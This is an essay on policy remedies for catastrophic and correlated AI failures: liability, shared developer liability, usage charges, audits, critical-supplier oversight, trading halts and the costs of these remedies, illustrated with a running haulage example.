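Some disasters would cost more than any firm or insurer could pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes collecting part of the money earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that reveals a risk of such a disaster, a court would add punitive damages for the disaster that could have happened.

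The haulier with $20m of assets and a 1% yearly chance of a $100m tanker disaster would leave $80m of the damage unpaid, or $800,000 a year on average. If the same weakness in its AI system also caused a minor chemical spill in 10% of years, an extra $8m in damages for each spill would average $800,000 a year, matching the unpaid damage, and the haulier could afford each payment. If spills happened in only 2% of years, the extra damages would have to be $40m, twice its assets.

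The proposal therefore depends on small accidents being much more common than large ones. Weil accepts this in the discussion below *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of the idea. He also accepts that firms might prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. The haulier, for example, could fit better valves to prevent small spills and still send tankers through crowded tunnels. Weil would base the damages on how much preventing small accidents also reduces the risk of large ones, which a court could find very hard to estimate.

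American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. Weil thinks changing this would probably require legislation. His wider plan includes strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with an AI system's dangerous capabilities.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung give liability a smaller role, mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate advanced AI properly. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. Shavell's considerations support both sides. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability, but they could not pay for a catastrophe, which favours regulation. For ordinary reliability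 failures the dispute matters less, because firms can usually pay and the bigger problem is that many victims never claim.

### Making developers share liability

Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (2025) proposes that if a leading AI developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other leading developers should pay the rest, with the riskier ones paying more. The proposal is based on the American system in which insurers help pay the claims of a failed insurer.

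Suppose one of five equally risky developers causes $100bn of damage and can pay only $40bn. Each of the other four would owe $15bn of the remaining $60bn. If every developer had a 0.1% yearly chance of causing such a disaster, each would expect to pay an average of $60m a year for its rivals' failures. A safety technique that halved the risk at all five would save each developer $30m a year, so a developer that had the technique would have a reason to share it with its competitors.

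The developer that causes the disaster still pays no more than $40bn. Its own incentive improves only if its rivals can inspect and pressure it, which may raise confidentiality and competition-law problems. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from measures such as computing power and revenue from AI, but by those measures a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. If the same flaw caused disasters at all five developers, no solvent rival would be left to pay.

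The scheme would probably not help with the hauliers' $1bn standstill, which a large developer might be able to pay for alone. Sharing liability also does nothing if the developer isn't liable, for example because its contracts limit what it owes customers to a year's fees.

### Charging for a crowded model

Each haulier that starts using a shared model raises the expected cost of a joint failure by about $200,000 a year for every haulier already using it. A charge that rises with the number of users would make hauliers take some of this added cost into account.

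Suppose seven of the ten hauliers use one model, two use another and one uses a third. The most popular model is worth $5,000 a year more to each haulier than either of the others. A regulator charges every haulier $4,000 a year for each other haulier on its model, so the seven owe $24,000 each. Switching to the least popular model would cut a haulier's charge to $4,000, so some switch, until the split is four, three and three. The expected cost of joint failures falls from $5.4m to $3.5m a year if the models' failures are unrelated.

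All ten hauliers still gain from delegating at this charge. A charge of the full $200,000 would leave at most one haulier using each model. On the illustrative figures that would be efficient, because a second user saves $80,000 a year but adds about $300,000 of expected losses. This assumes that losses grow with the square of the number of failures.

Bank regulators use a similar tool when they make the most important banks hold extra capital. UK regulators are considering a charge on critical suppliers to financial firms, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). That charge would only pay for supervision, so it would not reflect the harm a supplier's failure could cause.

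A usage charge may be less effective than intended for two reasons. Hauliers may not know which model their dispatching product uses, so the regulator would have to get that information from vendors. The charge also counts two models as separate even if they make the same mistakes. If the models' errors were as correlated as those found on forecasting questions, the new split would cut the expected cost only from $5.9m to $5.3m.

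### Why a second provider may not help

A regulator could instead require each haulier to have two providers. This can work well against outages, because a haulier notices when its main system stops and can switch to the backup, provided the backup can handle the extra demand. But if the main system produces a bad schedule on time, the haulier has no reason to switch.

Running both systems every day and comparing their answers would catch some of these mistakes. In the earlier example with 1,000 difficult mornings, each system failed on 100. They failed together on 60, and on 45 of those they made the same mistake. A comparison would reveal 55 of the first system's 100 failures and miss the other 45. It would also raise 40 false alarms, when the first system was right and the second was wrong. More capable models may share even more of their behaviour, as Ross and colleagues found with AI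 traders, so buying two of the best models could be a poor way to catch errors.

### Auditing models for shared errors

Individual firms have little reason to measure how often their systems fail on the same cases as their rivals' systems. A public authority could measure this by running all the leading systems on a secret set of cases and publishing how often each pair fails together. Insurers could then use the results to set premiums, and a regulator could base a usage charge on shared errors instead of the number of users.

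The published measure has to be hard to manipulate. Suppose one of the two dispatching systems started failing on another 100 mornings when the other worked correctly. The agreement score, corrected for accuracy, would fall from 0.56 to 0.31, although the two would still fail together on the same 60 mornings. A developer could therefore make its system look more independent by making it worse. Publishing the number of shared failures alongside the score would show that this number had not fallen.

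UK regulators have begun to consider monitoring of this kind. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) reports that a review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) recommended using AI to supervise financial firms, partly to find problems that arise because many firms share models, cloud services and data. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes connecting one firm's tests with the risk to a whole industry as still an open problem.

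### Overseeing critical suppliers

Finance already has rules for suppliers whose failure could affect many firms. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets financial supervisors oversee critical technology providers directly. The first annual report under DORA found that outside suppliers caused a third of technology failures (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

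The UK has a similar regime. The Treasury designated four cloud and technology companies as critical in July 2026 and five more suppliers in November. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) lists all nine, and none is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The list includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also supply AI models, but the oversight covers only specific services that matter to the whole financial system.

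The EU's first list of critical providers also included large cloud companies, as National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* reports, but no specialist AI developer. However, European supervisors expect AI firms to come under direct DORA oversight, according to Seyfferth (2026), in *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen*. In the UK, a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of "high-materiality" systems, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*.

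Designating an AI developer would not guarantee effective oversight. Many suppliers are foreign, and Reed and colleagues expect some of the suppliers' governments to object. Regulators may also lack the expertise to find risks in the information they collect, so the researchers suggest requiring the major AI providers to do that analysis. Microsoft, one of the companies under UK oversight, helped fund their work. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, raise a similar doubt about how much control EU regulators would have over American cloud companies.

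Shelby objects that these rules mainly cover outages. An AI system can keep answering promptly while its answers get worse, perhaps because the developer has changed the model, and a monitor that checks only whether the service is running won't detect the decline. Shelby would require firms to set in advance the level of inaccuracy that counts as a failure.

Firms would also have to test their backups. Shelby argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Suppose all ten hauliers share a model, and each keeps enough dispatchers to handle half its loads if the model stops. Ten stopped hauliers would then do as much damage as five without backup, and the expected cost would fall from $10m to $2.5m a year. If half of the joint failures were bad schedules that nobody noticed, the dispatchers would not step in for those, and the cost would fall only to about $6.3m.

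### Trading rules after the flash crash

In the flash crash, trading firms reacted to one another, so requirements for individual suppliers would not have prevented it. American regulators and exchanges instead added rules that require checks on orders before they reach the market and pauses in trading when prices move too fast.

| Rule | How it works |
|---|---|
| Order checks (2010) | Brokers must block orders that exceed set limits or appear to be mistakes |
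| Ban on stub quotes (2010) | Market makers must keep their bids and offers fairly close to the current price |
| Price bands (2013) | Trades in a share must stay close to its average price over the previous five minutes, usually within 5% for large companies. If the price is stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes |
| Market-wide halts (2013) | All share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again at 13%. It stops for the day at 20% |

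The rule requiring order checks did not prevent Knight Capital's losses in 2012, although it had been in force for about a year. Knight's checks were inadequate, and regulators did not discover this in time.

The price bands faced a severe test on 24 August 2015, when American shares fell sharply at the opening after losses in China. The S&P 500 fell by about 5%, too little for a market-wide halt, but SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 individual shares and funds. One large ETF that tracks the index fell by as much as 26% before recovering.

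The halts were partly to blame. A pause made sense for each share on its own, but when trading in some shares stopped or started late, traders could not tell what a fund holding those shares was worth, so many stopped bidding for the fund. Some halts also interrupted prices that were rising back towards normal. Exchanges later changed how they restart trading after a halt.

In March 2020, the market-wide halts stopped trading four times as fears about the coronavirus spread. Each time, trading resumed without a repeat of the extreme prices of 2010, but it is hard to know what would have happened without the halts.

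A badly chosen threshold for halting trading can encourage selling. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. The markets closed early on two of the first four days, and the regulator then suspended the rule. Many people blamed investors who had rushed to sell before trading stopped.

### A brake for AI agents outside finance

A stock exchange can see prices change in real time and stop everyone from trading there. No single body in the haulage industry can do the same. The industry's nearest warning sign might be the share of urgent bookings that hauliers refuse, but that information is spread across many companies and booking platforms. Someone would have to collect it, set a threshold in advance and have the authority to act.

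Slowing bookings down would usually be better than stopping them completely. Five minutes without share trading harms few people, but a hospital may need a delivery that day. When refusals rise sharply, platforms could stop customers' AI agents from sending the same load to nine hauliers at once, put urgent loads in a queue and require a person to approve large orders. The hauliers' systems could accept fewer loads instead of shutting down.

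Suppose these measures cut *R*, the average number of others that each stopped haulier brings down, from 0.8 to 0.5. On the earlier figures, the total loss would fall from $50m to $20m. The first haulier's internalised share would rise from 12% to 30%, but only because others lose less. It would still pay $6m, so it would have no more reason than before to prevent the first failure.

The order checks are easier to copy. A firm or platform can limit how much an AI agent may spend or book in an hour, whatever the agent decides. Reed and colleagues say that people supervising AI agents also need live access to records of the agents' actions, and perhaps the power to suspend them. As in the 2015 halts, restarting also needs a plan, because ten hauliers that reopen bookings at the same moment could face another surge.

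### Whether existing tools are enough

Advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, think financial regulators already have most of the tools they need. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, give a qualified "yes" to whether existing tools can handle the systemic risks from AI. They recommend some changes:

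- adjusting how much capital and easily sold assets banks must hold
- using trading halts more widely and more often
- labelling financial products that rely on AI
- making AI providers bear some of the losses they cause

The last change would raise the developer's share of a loss, as liability does, but the advisers point out that legal responsibility must be clear first.

Their qualification covers the risks that matter most for joint failures, which are reliance on a few AI providers and the use of similar models. Addressing these may need "fundamental changes beyond the current prudential framework", meaning the rules that keep financial firms sound. The advisers also note that DORA is designed to keep critical providers running and does not cover the systemic risks those providers create. Their judgement assumes that AI will keep developing much as it had up to autumn 2025.

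Hacker and colleagues find a different gap in the EU's AI Act. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply only to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. An older model that runs ten dispatching products could fall outside those duties, even if its failure would stop ten hauliers. A model could also lose its classification when a better one comes out, even if just as many firms still depend on it. Hacker and colleagues would treat synchronised failures of several models as a separate level of systemic risk.

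The two positions are compatible, because the advisers ask mainly whether the financial system could absorb a shock, and the critics ask whether anyone is watching for its source. The critics have the stronger case outside finance. Hauliers, for example, have no capital requirements, no market-wide halts and usually no regulator with a list of their critical suppliers.

### What the remedies cost

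A remedy that applies only to AI can delay the adoption of safer systems. Suppose a haulier can halve its yearly chance of a serious failure, from 2% to 1%, by replacing its human dispatcher with an AI system. Bystanders recover $1m after a human dispatcher's mistake but $2m after the AI system's, because only AI is under strict liability. The haulier then expects to pay them $20,000 a year either way, so liability gives it no reason to switch. If strict liability covered both, switching to AI would save it $20,000 a year. Waymo estimates that its cars had avoided 841 injury crashes by June 2026. On that estimate, a rule that had kept them off surface streets would have led to many more injuries.

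Separate systems also duplicate work, because each developer has to find and fix the same faults. Overlapping regulation adds to the duplication. Reed and colleagues expect AI providers to face different and sometimes contradictory rules in different countries.

Variety can also keep worse models in use. Suppose the best model fails 1% of the time and the second best 2%, and their failures are unrelated. Moving five of the ten hauliers from the best model to the second best cuts the expected cost of joint failures from $10m to $7.6m a year, but raises the expected number of serious failures from 0.10 to 0.15 a year. This would help customers who need another haulier in an emergency, but motorists would face more crashes.
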